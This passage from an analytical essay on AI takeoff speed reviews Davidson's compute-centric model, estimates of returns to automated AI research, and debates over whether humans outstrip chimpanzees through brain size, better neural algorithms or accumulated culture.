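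That speed increases along the way because AI helps with the research. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the research tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Output can rise further because there are far more AIs than there were people doing the automated tasks, but the remaining human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's guess about how strongly they limit it, the upper bound is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research between two and eight times as productive. The same reasoning applies to the wider economy, which can then pay for larger training runs.

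| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model without help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

The middle 80 per cent of the simulations ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson agreed with Christiano that takeoff would probably be continuous.

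Davidson's best guess is close to the borderline of Christiano's test, which is whether the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he expected the economy's doubling time to fall by a factor of three or four on a couple of occasions, and put the chance of a more than eightfold drop above 20 per cent. Christiano's best guess in 2017 had been drops of about twofold.

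In Davidson's model, a slower takeoff can also bring full automation sooner. If full automation still requires 10³⁶ operations, a wider gap means that AI able to do a fifth of the work needs fewer operations, so it arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

### Chimpanzees, rats and IQ scores

Davidson used the hominin record to help choose the size of the gap, one of the most important numbers in his model. Human brains have about three times as many neurons as those of chimpanzees. Davidson guessed that improvements in the brain's "software" might have added another factor of three, making humans computationally about ten times as capable. If a chimpanzee stands for AI that can do a fifth of mental work, full automation would require a model ten times as large. By a common rule for training language models, a tenfold larger model also needs ten times as much data, so training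 it takes 100 times as much computation.

Davidson made a second estimate from how much computation a brain does while it learns. Humans and chimpanzees spend about the same time learning, so the larger human brain does about three times as much computation. He raised this to ten times to allow for better software. Together, the two methods suggest a 10- to 100-fold gap, far below his final guess of 10,000-fold. So the comparison with chimpanzees, which Davidson quantified, still points towards a fast takeoff, as it did for Yudkowsky.

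The weak point of the chimpanzee comparison is its assumption that a chimpanzee can stand for AI that does a fifth of all mental work. No chimpanzee could do a fifth of an office worker's job. Choosing a different animal changes the estimate greatly. Davidson thought it "not crazy" that rats could do a fifth of mental tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would make the gap 10,000 to a million. This estimate quantifies Christiano's argument about changing selection pressures. If animals that weren't selected for mental work are much less useful than their brains would allow, the first useful AI can be much weaker than a chimpanzee in general ability, and the takeoff will start earlier and last longer. Davidson found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible than the rat one.

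Davidson also compared people with one another. In the studies he used, people with brains 10 per cent larger scored about 4.5 IQ points higher. Extrapolated to a brain ten times as large, this gives a gain of 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. No such brains exist, and Davidson called the extrapolation heroic. But in his strongest case for a fast takeoff, he described these correlations as the only evidence about how ability grows with size within the human range.

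Davidson rated the importance of his evidence from 1 to 5, giving animal comparisons a 2 and human brain sizes a 3. He gave a 4 to differences in how much training AI needs for different kinds of work, which pointed to a roughly 100,000-fold gap. He did not say that he averaged these figures, but a weighted average of his direct estimates, in factors of ten, is 4.2, close to his final 4. Removing the animal comparisons raises the average to 4.4, which lengthens the takeoff by about five months in his simple calculation, where effective compute grows tenfold every two years. Removing the human brain sizes too raises it to 5 and adds more than another year.

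### Whether research can feed itself

Once AI can do all the research, the gap no longer matters, and the speed of takeoff depends on whether the AIs get better at improving algorithms faster than further improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky raised the same question in 2013 in *New report*, asking whether a process of reinvesting thought in better thinking will "die out or blow up". He tried to estimate k, the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces, from hominin fossils. Later researchers have tried to estimate a similar number, r, from the recent history of AI research.

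The number r is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient. Davidson estimated r at about 1.25 in 2023. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson used r in a study for Forethought, a research organisation, to examine whether automated research could produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which software improves faster and faster without any more computers.

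Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run, so research effort arrives twice as fast. But for software to double again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes

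2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Davidson thought the first doubling after full automation would take a month or less. The last column below assumes exactly a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 53 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 6 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, until it meets a physical limit, and slows down when r is below 1. With r at 1.2 and no physical limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months.

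This threshold is less sharp than Yudkowsky's. Research with r below 1 continues indefinitely because the AIs keep working after each gain, whereas a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. Even with r at 0.7, software improves a thousandfold in less than five years if the first doubling takes a month. Whether a takeoff feels sudden therefore depends at least as much on how fast research is going when AI takes it over as on whether r is above 1.

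In a second Forethought study in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a steep acceleration and a marked slowdown. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten.

Limited computing power may also slow the process more than this calculation allows. Researchers have to test new algorithms by training models, and the data used to estimate r come from a period when research teams and their computing power were both growing. If experiments were an important part of that progress, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips will achieve less than the estimates of r imply. Davidson's 2023 model includes such a limit, but he had little evidence about how tight it is.

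### The models of 2025

Davidson had assumed how quickly investment would grow once the world "woke up" to AI's potential, and he admitted that this was crude. In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, investors instead decide how much to spend by weighing the cost of chips and research against what automation will earn them. Effective compute still determines how many tasks AI can do, as in Davidson's model.

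*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, divides the takeoff into milestones, beginning with AI that writes code as well as the best human programmers. For each step, its forecasters estimated how long people would take without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would be speeding up research at that stage. They guessed a factor of about five for the first milestone and several hundred later. The group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Research taste matters more when computing power for experiments is scarce.

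These forecasters think in terms of the length of the tasks AI can do, an idea Cotra's work on horizons helped popularize. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin serious self-improvement once it could handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. This guess is about AI research and doesn't compare any stage of AI to an animal.

### How fast algorithms improve

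Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress, so the best estimates of that progress matter to every later model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. This is twice the rate Alexander used and far above the 30 per cent a year Cotra expected. It also exceeds the 3.6-fold annual growth in computing power, so on this estimate better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in effective compute.

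The spread between these estimates weakens the claim that compute-centric models use measured inputs, because a developer can count operations precisely but not the gain from better algorithms. Davidson's unit is operations with 2020 algorithms. In that unit, a 2026 training run of 10²⁶ operations counts as about 5 × 10²⁶ if algorithms improved by 30 per cent a year for six years, 7 × 10²⁸ if they improved threefold a year, and 5 × 10³⁰ if they improved sixfold a year. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, which is the size of the whole gap that AI has to cross in Davidson's takeoff.

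Faster progress in algorithms doesn't necessarily mean a higher r, because research effort has grown quickly too. If cumulative effort doubles every year, algorithms that improve threefold a year imply an r of about 1.6, and a sixfold improvement implies about 2.6. If effort grows fourfold a year, the same rates imply about 0.8 and 1.3. A reasonable disagreement about how to count research effort, such as whether to include the computing used for experiments, can therefore move r from above 1 to below it. One reason to include that computing is that researchers need it to test new algorithms.

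Even so, people will be able to test these estimates of r against what happens as AI takes over more of the research, which they could not do for k with the fossils Yudkowsky used.

### Why the models moved on

According to Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report, the modellers worked with computation partly because it is relatively easy to measure, whereas data and algorithms have no standard units. Another reason the guide gives is that many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them.

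Davidson wrote that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argued for accelerating growth without trying to ground it in data or make quantitative predictions, and that his own model did both. Yudkowsky had also wanted to test returns curves against history, and listed Moore's law and computer chess as possible evidence alongside hominins. Davidson's work arguably takes up that proposal with better data.

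Davidson also gave limited weight to comparisons between brains because they ignore how uneven AI's abilities are. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. AI may therefore automate much work long before it resembles a capable human in general, which makes the real gap wider than brain sizes suggest.

None of these reasons is that the evolution analogy is wrong, and the modellers did not give Christiano's or Pope's objections as a reason for dropping it. They more likely dropped it because the rapid growth of AI after 2020 gave forecasters something more direct to extrapolate, though this is an inference. Cotra and Davidson had both taken part in, or drawn on, the older debate, and both kept some biology in their calculations.

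### What effective compute cannot represent

In Davidson's framework, developers reach full automation by improving and scaling up the kind of AI they already have, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". Yudkowsky expected such a discovery, and Byrnes specifically expected a brain-like learning algorithm. Compute-centric models are built on the assumption that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, so they can't be used to refute either prediction.

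An improvement in algorithms counts as a doubling if it gives developers the same result with half the computation. This definition works well when a new algorithm does an old job with less computation, but it doesn't apply when the new algorithm does something the old ones could not do with any amount of computation. Cotra's 2020 report allowed for breakthroughs that would take the computation needed for a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible", though her main forecast relied on steady gains.

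Davidson thought there was about a 6 per cent chance of a substantial jump near the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at earlier rates arriving at once. He also thought a takeoff of less than a year was about 10 percentage points more likely than his simulations indicated, mostly because of such jumps.

The compute-centric models fit the record up to early 2026 fairly well. Alexander found only two clear changes of trend in AI's recent history, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and another around 2024, when developers began to let models think for longer before answering. He didn't think the second was large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. It did change what developers got from a given amount of training, roughly as Yudkowsky had warned, but forecasters could at least partly express the change in the units they already used. Davidson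 had already cited an OpenAI result in which producing 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Yudkowsky's prediction of when AI would arrive has held up better than his prediction of why. He had argued that it would come before the 2050s, either because the existing approach would pay off sooner than Cotra thought or because someone would find a better one. So far, the existing approach has paid off sooner.

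The human–chimpanzee gap poses the same problem of units. Davidson counts the improvement in hominin brains as a factor of three in size and another factor of three in software. He therefore assumes that a large enough chimpanzee brain would do what a human brain does. If it would not, no amount of extra brain tissue could match the change in the algorithm, and his calculation leaves out the part of the human case that Yudkowsky considered most important.

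## Did humans get bigger brains or better algorithms?

Davidson's factor of three for better software in human brains was a guess, but much of the argument about evolution and AI depends on how large that factor was. If a human brain is mostly an enlarged ape brain, then humans became far more capable mainly because their brains grew, and AI developers can hope for similar gains from more computing power. If a new algorithm made the difference, the human case looks more like a discovery, and one AI project might suddenly make a similar one.

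The link to takeoff speed is weaker than this suggests. A threefold increase in size is small for an AI developer, so if size alone separated humans from chimpanzees, scaling up a familiar design could also have sudden effects. And if the decisive algorithm evolved long before humans did, AI may already have its equivalent. Cotra raised that possibility with Yudkowsky in 2021, after he clarified when he thought the algorithm evolved.

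### The 2013 position

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic". He found some support for this in John von Neumann, who did far more science than most people without a brain even twice the usual size. He also argued that a brain 25 per cent larger than average cannot be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have one.

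Yudkowsky thought size mattered too. His argument that better algorithms make extra brain tissue more valuable also works in reverse, because extra tissue makes better algorithms more useful. He compared this to a $1 million innovation that improves everything a company does by 1 per cent, which is well worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. When two causes multiply each other's effects, nobody can neatly divide the credit between them. If size and software each contributed a factor of three, as Davidson guessed, either change alone would have made humans only three times as capable as chimpanzees instead of nine.

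In 2013 he also thought someone might set off an intelligence explosion just by running an existing AI on vastly more hardware, without a new algorithm at the last step. He saw no conflict between crediting better algorithms and describing human brains as enlarged chimpanzee brains, since evolution could have improved existing circuits without building new organs.

### Dinosaurs and the 2021 clarification

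When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked on 21 September 2021, Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his views on takeoff would change if the step from chimpanzees to humans had come mostly from bigger brains. He replied that this would be "a pretty different world in a lot of ways". He said he would find intelligence less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same and got predictable returns.

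Cotra had searched the 2013 report for a calculation of how quickly humans should have evolved if brain size was what mattered, but found only qualitative statements. She thought a few million years was plausible if intelligence had not helped much with survival. Yudkowsky had no calculation ready but sketched one. He argued that a given amount of brain tissue uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy, so if more tissue predictably brought more intelligence, large dinosaurs should have become clever long before hominins. It should be easier still for elephants, whose brains are already enormous and would need only more synapses, the connections between neurons.

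Christiano guessed that the human advantage came primarily from brain size or the number of neurons. He pointed out that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds well before humans appeared. Chimpanzees are about as clever as other animals get, and he thought it would be too much of a coincidence if the cause of their cleverness was unrelated to the cause of ours. Yudkowsky replied that brains should grow fastest in the cleverest animals if good algorithms make extra brain tissue more useful. Both explanations fit the acceleration, so we can't use it to choose between them.

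Yudkowsky then conceded, apparently without noticing how much it mattered to the others, that most of the human advantage over dinosaurs predated hominins. He said hominins must have had a lot that dinosaurs lacked, but 95 per cent of it should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, because natural selection is fairly smooth. Cotra observed that he had argued for an innovation between dinosaurs and humans, not for a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later innovation in the same way, and apologized for answering a different question. He still expected many genetic changes to brain circuits during hominin evolution, because he doubted that extra synapses would have helped enough without them. He was more confident that hominins had started with better algorithms than dinosaurs had.

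The next day, in the conversation Shulman and Yudkowsky had begun, Cotra summarized Yudkowsky's clarified position. She wrote that he claimed some algorithmic innovation between dinosaurs and a primate or bird had let those lines scale better, but did not claim a giant one between chimpanzees and humans. One reader asked where he had clarified this, and thought he still expected new algorithms to have appeared in the human line. He did still expect that, but Cotra had ruled out only a giant innovation. In 2013 Yudkowsky had been almost certain that algorithms explained most of the human–chimpanzee difference, and by 2021 he was most confident about a much earlier change.

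Cotra then asked why he still thought the matching innovation in AI was yet to come. It could already have happened, either in the 1960s with the invention of neural networks or in the 1980s with backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train them. After that, AI developers might need only more computing power and routine improvements, just as evolution had needed only larger brains and modest adjustments to get from early primates to humans.

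Cotra pressed the point again when Yudkowsky and Christiano continued their discussion. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane could be a sudden event without being made of completely new materials. This is a reasonable argument that familiar parts can produce sudden success, but it doesn't answer Cotra's question. If the parts are already familiar, the hominin record is no reason to think AI lacks an important one.

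Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to a measurable disagreement when they compared brains with neural networks. Christiano would accept that the change from smaller-brained ancestors to humans was something like the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to transformers, if evolution had already made about ten similar changes. He estimated that a well-tuned LSTM needed about three times as much computation to match a transformer. One such change would equal the whole software factor that Davidson later guessed.

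Yudkowsky suggested 27 genetic changes in the human line and 243 before it. Christiano accepted the ratio but thought 27 large changes implausible. If each contributed a factor of three and they multiplied, their combined effect would be a factor of about 7.6 trillion. Smaller changes would give a much smaller total, so the number of changes is a poor guide to their importance without an estimate of what each one did.

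### Counting neurons

Shulman answered the dinosaur argument with the work of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei. Her counts show that brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents, but only to the power of 1.1 in primates. Extra neurons therefore add much more weight to a rodent's brain than to a primate's.

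| Increase in neurons | Increase in rodent brain mass | Increase in primate brain mass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 times | 40 times | 13 times |
| 100 times | 1,585 times | 158 times |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and weighs about 1.4 kg. A rat has roughly 200 million neurons in a brain of 1.8 g, so it would need 430 times as many to match a human. Under the rodent rule, its brain would then weigh 430^1.6 × 1.8 g, or about 29 kg. The same calculation starting from the capybara, a much larger rodent, gives about 45 kg. Among living animals, a capybara's brain weighs 76 g and a capuchin monkey's only 52 g, but the capuchin has more than twice as many neurons.

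Shulman called this evidence of a hardware innovation that let primates add neurons without making their brains impossibly heavy. Signals also cross a compact brain faster. Birds pack neurons even more tightly. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019) gives up to 200,000 neurons per milligram for birds and 25,000 for humans. These figures probably describe the cortex and its equivalent in birds, since a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kg, averages about 61,000 per milligram. If Shulman is right, denser packing explains at least part of what Yudkowsky credited to better algorithms in primates and birds.

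Elephants are a weaker counterexample to the idea that bigger brains explain human intelligence than they first appear. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and Shulman suggested that elephants use them to control their trunks. The human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as an elephant's, in half the mass.

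People who think size explains human intelligence risk choosing whichever measure puts humans on top. When another animal scores too well, they can switch from brain mass to total neurons, then to neurons in the cortex, and then to synapses. Cortical neurons are a sensible choice, because the cortex handles much of planning and language. But the theory would be more convincing if its supporters had settled on that measure before researchers found that elephants have more neurons than humans.

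Neuron packing doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's argument about the brain's energy use either. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates. If this holds for elephants, a billion extra neurons would use about as much energy in an elephant as in a human, but a much smaller share of the elephant's total energy use.

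Shulman replied that elephants also gain less from intelligence, since they have no hands and their food takes little skill to find. He guessed that the benefit might be 4 to 10 times smaller than for humans. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use rises with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of body weight, so the elephant has 12 to 16 times as much energy available. On these figures, extra neurons should still be more worthwhile for elephants than for humans. Dinosaurs may have had less energy available, because a cold-blooded animal uses about a tenth of the energy of a mammal its size. Shulman admitted he did not find his explanations fully satisfying.

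Neuron counts fit well with Christiano's view of the step from apes to humans. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate with its number of neurons. The balance between the cortex and the rest of the brain is also as expected, and some other primates have proportionally more neurons in the cortex. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable. But these patterns describe only how many cells a brain has and where they are. A brain that fits them can still process information in a new way, just as two computers with the same chips can run very different programs.

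### Brain volume and IQ

Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and measured mental ability in humans at 0.3 to 0.4, after correcting for errors in the tests. Christiano used this correlation to estimate how intelligent a human with a chimpanzee-sized brain would be. His estimate was about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of about 40. He thought this was roughly in the range of a real chimpanzee, after allowing for modest human adaptations to culture. He had expected chimpanzees to be far less intelligent than their brain size predicted, so the result made him take brain size more seriously as an explanation.

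The calculation is easy to reconstruct. Human brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, and human brains are 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's. Shrinking a human brain to chimpanzee size takes about 12.5 steps of 10 per cent, each equal to one standard deviation. Multiplying by a correlation of 0.3 between brain volume and IQ gives 3.8 standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 44.

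However, this assumes that each percentage change in size has the same effect. If each millilitre has the same effect, a chimpanzee's brain is only seven standard deviations below the human average, which gives an IQ of about 68. The range among living people is too narrow to show which assumption is right. Yudkowsky also objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small healthy ones. Nobody has a common scale for comparing such people with chimpanzees, so Christiano's check is weak support at best.

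Brain size could explain much of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees even though it explains little of the variation among humans, because human brains vary little in size. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 means that brain volume accounts for only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in ability between people. Shulman also cited a genetic correlation of 0.24, which leaves about 94 per cent of the genetic variation in ability unexplained by brain size. He thought the rest might come from harmful mutations, the length of childhood, or how much attention people give to learning.

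### Genes and development

Yudkowsky said that evidence of brain-related mutations of known age would help his side if the mutations did something other than make the brain bigger. He also mentioned that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives figures that support him. The prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex (the largest part of the cortex) in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. If the human neocortex is three times as large as the chimpanzee's, its prefrontal part is 5.3 times as large and the rest 2.5 times.

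But the prefrontal share was already rising as primate brains grew, from about 10 per cent in small primates to 17 per cent in chimpanzees, so the human figure could continue that trend. Christiano allowed for such changes by including in his "size" explanation improvements that normally come with size and resemble earlier ones in primates. This is more realistic than a theory of size alone, but it makes the two positions harder to tell apart.

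Some genetic changes fit the idea that evolution produced bigger brains rather than better algorithms. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of one protein segment drove the growth in neuron numbers in monkeys, apes and humans. The NOTCH2NL genes, which work only in the human lineage, keep stem cells in the developing cortex dividing for longer, so the cells produce more neurons.

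Other changes affect how neurons connect. SRGAP2C, a gene that appeared in hominins between two and three million years ago, makes synapses mature more slowly and grow more densely when researchers add it to mice. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reviews the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the fetal cortex that helps set up the cortex's connections and is especially prominent in humans. The same review describes the adult human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

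SRGAP2C comes close to the evidence Yudkowsky asked for, since it is datable and does more than enlarge the brain. But it doesn't show that hominins acquired a new algorithm, because slower development and denser connections are more like new settings for an existing learning process. Biologists can't yet say how much either contributed to human thought.

### The scaling reading after GPT

The success of large language models made the size explanation more popular. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jake Cannell, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, argued that the brain runs a fairly simple general learning method that evolved several times and that AI researchers largely worked out in the 1990s. He called the human brain "just a scaled up primate brain". He estimated that humans use about ten times as much computation to learn as other primates do, with a factor of three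 from a larger brain, another three from a longer childhood and a little from adjustments. He thought this was enough for language to emerge.

Tenfold increases are common from one AI model to the next, so Cannell's account could support a sudden takeoff as easily as a gradual one. He avoided predicting a sudden takeoff by treating language as a threshold that can be crossed only once. His explanation therefore depends on what language and shared knowledge did for humans, as well as on brain size.

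Shulman told a similar "brute force story" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 and explained why other animals had not followed the same path. A long childhood is dangerous because an animal may die before it can use what it has learned. If a small animal has a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months, only one in 1,024 survives for 30 months. Humans had long lives and companions who could teach them, so they gained more from larger brains and longer childhoods. AI developers face nothing like this risk, because ten times as much training costs only about ten times as much money.

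He used the correlation between brain size and IQ, which he put at 0.25, to explain why human brains had not grown still larger. He counted a doubling of the brain as about eight standard deviations of size, which would raise ability by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. It would also raise the brain's share of the body's energy from 20 to 40 per cent. Someone who regularly faced famine or infection might do better to spend that energy elsewhere, but a company would willingly pay twice as much for such an improvement. This is another reason, besides the limits of childbirth, why the end of human brain growth is poor evidence that AI will stop benefiting from size.

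### What would settle it

The ideal experiment would give a chimpanzee a brain with as many neurons as a human's, change nothing else, and raise it among people. If it learned language and mathematics, size was enough. Nobody can run this experiment, but *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from Indonesia, is something like the reverse case. Its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, and it probably had larger-brained ancestors. If it thought much better than a chimpanzee, something other than size must have improved. It is associated with stone tools, but earlier hominins with small brains made tools too, so the tools aren't enough to establish how well it thought.

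AI Impacts' *investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* compared birds with primates because the two groups have very different brains but overlap in neuron numbers. Survey participants rated descriptions of animals' behaviour without knowing whether they came from birds or primates. Equal ratings at equal neuron counts would suggest that the number of neurons matters more than how the brain is arranged. They could also mean that both groups had evolved equally good algorithms, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed by 2021. No bird has nearly as many neurons as a human, so the comparison doesn't cover the disputed step to humans.

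Better genetic evidence would help test that step directly. Researchers would need to date the genetic changes that spread after humans split from chimpanzees, separate those that added neurons from those that altered circuits, and measure how the circuit changes affected learning. A few large improvements to learning would favour Yudkowsky's 2013 position, while many small adjustments to a growing brain would favour Christiano's.

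Yudkowsky also said that if GPT-style models stopped improving and needed a new architecture, he would take this as evidence that humans differed more fundamentally from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. Christiano objected that GPT-3 had already needed small technical changes that GPT-2 lacked. Yudkowsky didn't count those, but declined to say which changes would count because he didn't want to help anyone build more powerful AI.

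Without that criterion, it is hard to judge which view the progress since 2021 supports. So far the progress looks more like Christiano's mixture of growth and routine improvement than the result of a single missing discovery, but this is only indirect evidence about how hominins became so capable.

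## Did individual minds or accumulated culture make the difference?

Bigger brains and better algorithms would both make an individual person cleverer than a chimpanzee, but no individual could build a nuclear reactor from scratch. If humans owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to accumulated culture, that lead may be a one-time gain, much of which an AI trained on human writing already has. If individual ability made the difference, a mind somewhat better than ours might gain a similar lead over us.

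### One-time gains

Yudkowsky argued both sides in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He started from the facts that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Whatever part of humans' advantage over chimpanzees these facts explain can't also count as evidence for better brains.

One reply is that communication helps animals little if they can't understand the message. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never grasp linear algebra. But no single human brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity either. Speech and writing let thinking build up over centuries, and if the ability to do this is a threshold, the gain from crossing it can't be repeated.

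Yudkowsky answered that humans might be only 1 per cent of the way past this threshold. People can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, but AIs could act like thousands of telepathic Einsteins. He also raised the objection that the first 1 per cent might be worth more than all the rest. A thousand minds that share 1 per cent of their thinking might outdo a hundred million that share nothing, but a thousand that share everything might still lose to a hundred million that share 1 per cent.

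A simple formula produces this pattern, though he gave none. Suppose N minds each do one unit of thinking and can use a fraction c of the others' thinking. Each mind can then draw on 1 + c(N − 1) units.

| Number of minds | Fraction shared | Units each can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

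Going from no sharing to 1 per cent gives a hundred million minds a millionfold gain, and going from 1 per cent to complete sharing gives only another hundredfold. That supports the idea of a one-time gain, though another hundredfold would still be enormous. The result also depends on there being only a thousand AIs. A million AIs that shared everything would match a hundred million people who share 1 per cent, and we can't infer from human evolution how many AIs there will be.

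Yudkowsky's other counterexample was the printing press. If speech and writing had already brought most of the benefits of sharing knowledge, printing should have added little, yet the Industrial Revolution followed it. The sequence is suggestive at best, because the two were about three centuries apart and much else changed in between.

He also considered whether there is a threshold of generality. Humans can think about things that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no mind can be more general than ours. This idea resembles the principle in computer science that any computer able to simulate a certain simple machine can simulate every other computer.

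Yudkowsky found this much less convincing than the argument from communication. Someone who can't understand linear algebra could, with endless time and paper, simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could in principle do the same. He thought that a mind able to rewrite its own code to represent each problem in new ways would be more general than any human.

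He concluded that hominins may well have crossed thresholds, but that a species as young as ours was unlikely to be 99 per cent past one. He also thought that some thresholds almost certainly still lie ahead. The youth of our species is a weak reason, because it shows how recently we crossed a threshold, not how much remains beyond it. He had a stronger reason in the abilities he could name that humans lack, such as moving onto more hardware. He admitted that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

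### Culture and genes driving each other

*The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is the best-known account of human success as a product of culture. He argues that without the knowledge they learn from others, individual humans are not much more intelligent than other apes. Once a group has useful skills such as cooking and toolmaking, children who learn them quickly do better. Selection then favours bigger brains and better social learning, which allow the group to build up more skills, and the cycle repeats.

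Most species never begin to accumulate culture. A big brain uses a lot of energy and is worth having only if there is plenty to learn, but animals can't build up that much knowledge without big brains. Henrich suggests, in an account he calls speculative, that our ancestors overcame this problem after they came down from the trees. Life on the ground freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had dropped. Predators forced them into larger groups, where they could learn by watching one another. Lasting pair bonds gave children more known relatives, who could teach them and help to feed them while their brains slowly grew.

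His account still implies a sudden change by evolutionary standards, because the feedback loop it describes is hard to start but then sustains itself. People who find the account reassuring about AI think AI has no such loop left to start. Chimpanzees lack the skills for learning from others and have little worth learning from each other, and each lack helps to preserve the other. Developers, however, have trained language models from the beginning to use a vast stock of human text. That stock will grow fairly slowly until AIs add a lot to it.

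On this view, an AI slightly better than people at building on existing knowledge would speed up human progress, as a brilliant colleague would, but would not found its own civilization, as humans did. This is close to the version of Christiano's argument that Ngo examined. It leaves open whether an AI's ability to use existing text could improve suddenly.

Supporters also mention feral children, who grow up without human company and show no remarkable abilities. These cases are poor evidence, because severe neglect damages children in ways unrelated to missing knowledge.

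### Toddlers against apes

In the most cited experiment on the subject, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, such as following a reward hidden under moving cups, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

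| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which appear early in childhood and help them acquire other skills. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

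The social result depends heavily on the social learning scale, which consisted of only three trials and is one of three scales averaged into the overall social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. The scale was also narrow. In a later reply to critics, Herrmann's team explained that children more often copied the exact method they had seen, while apes often preferred to solve the problem their own way.

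The children and chimpanzees also differed on individual physical tasks. Only 23 per cent of the children used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 74 per cent of the chimpanzees. But the children did better on the three tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, such as choosing the cup that rattled. Herrmann and colleagues accepted that the special human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be an improvement in individual reasoning, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour culture.

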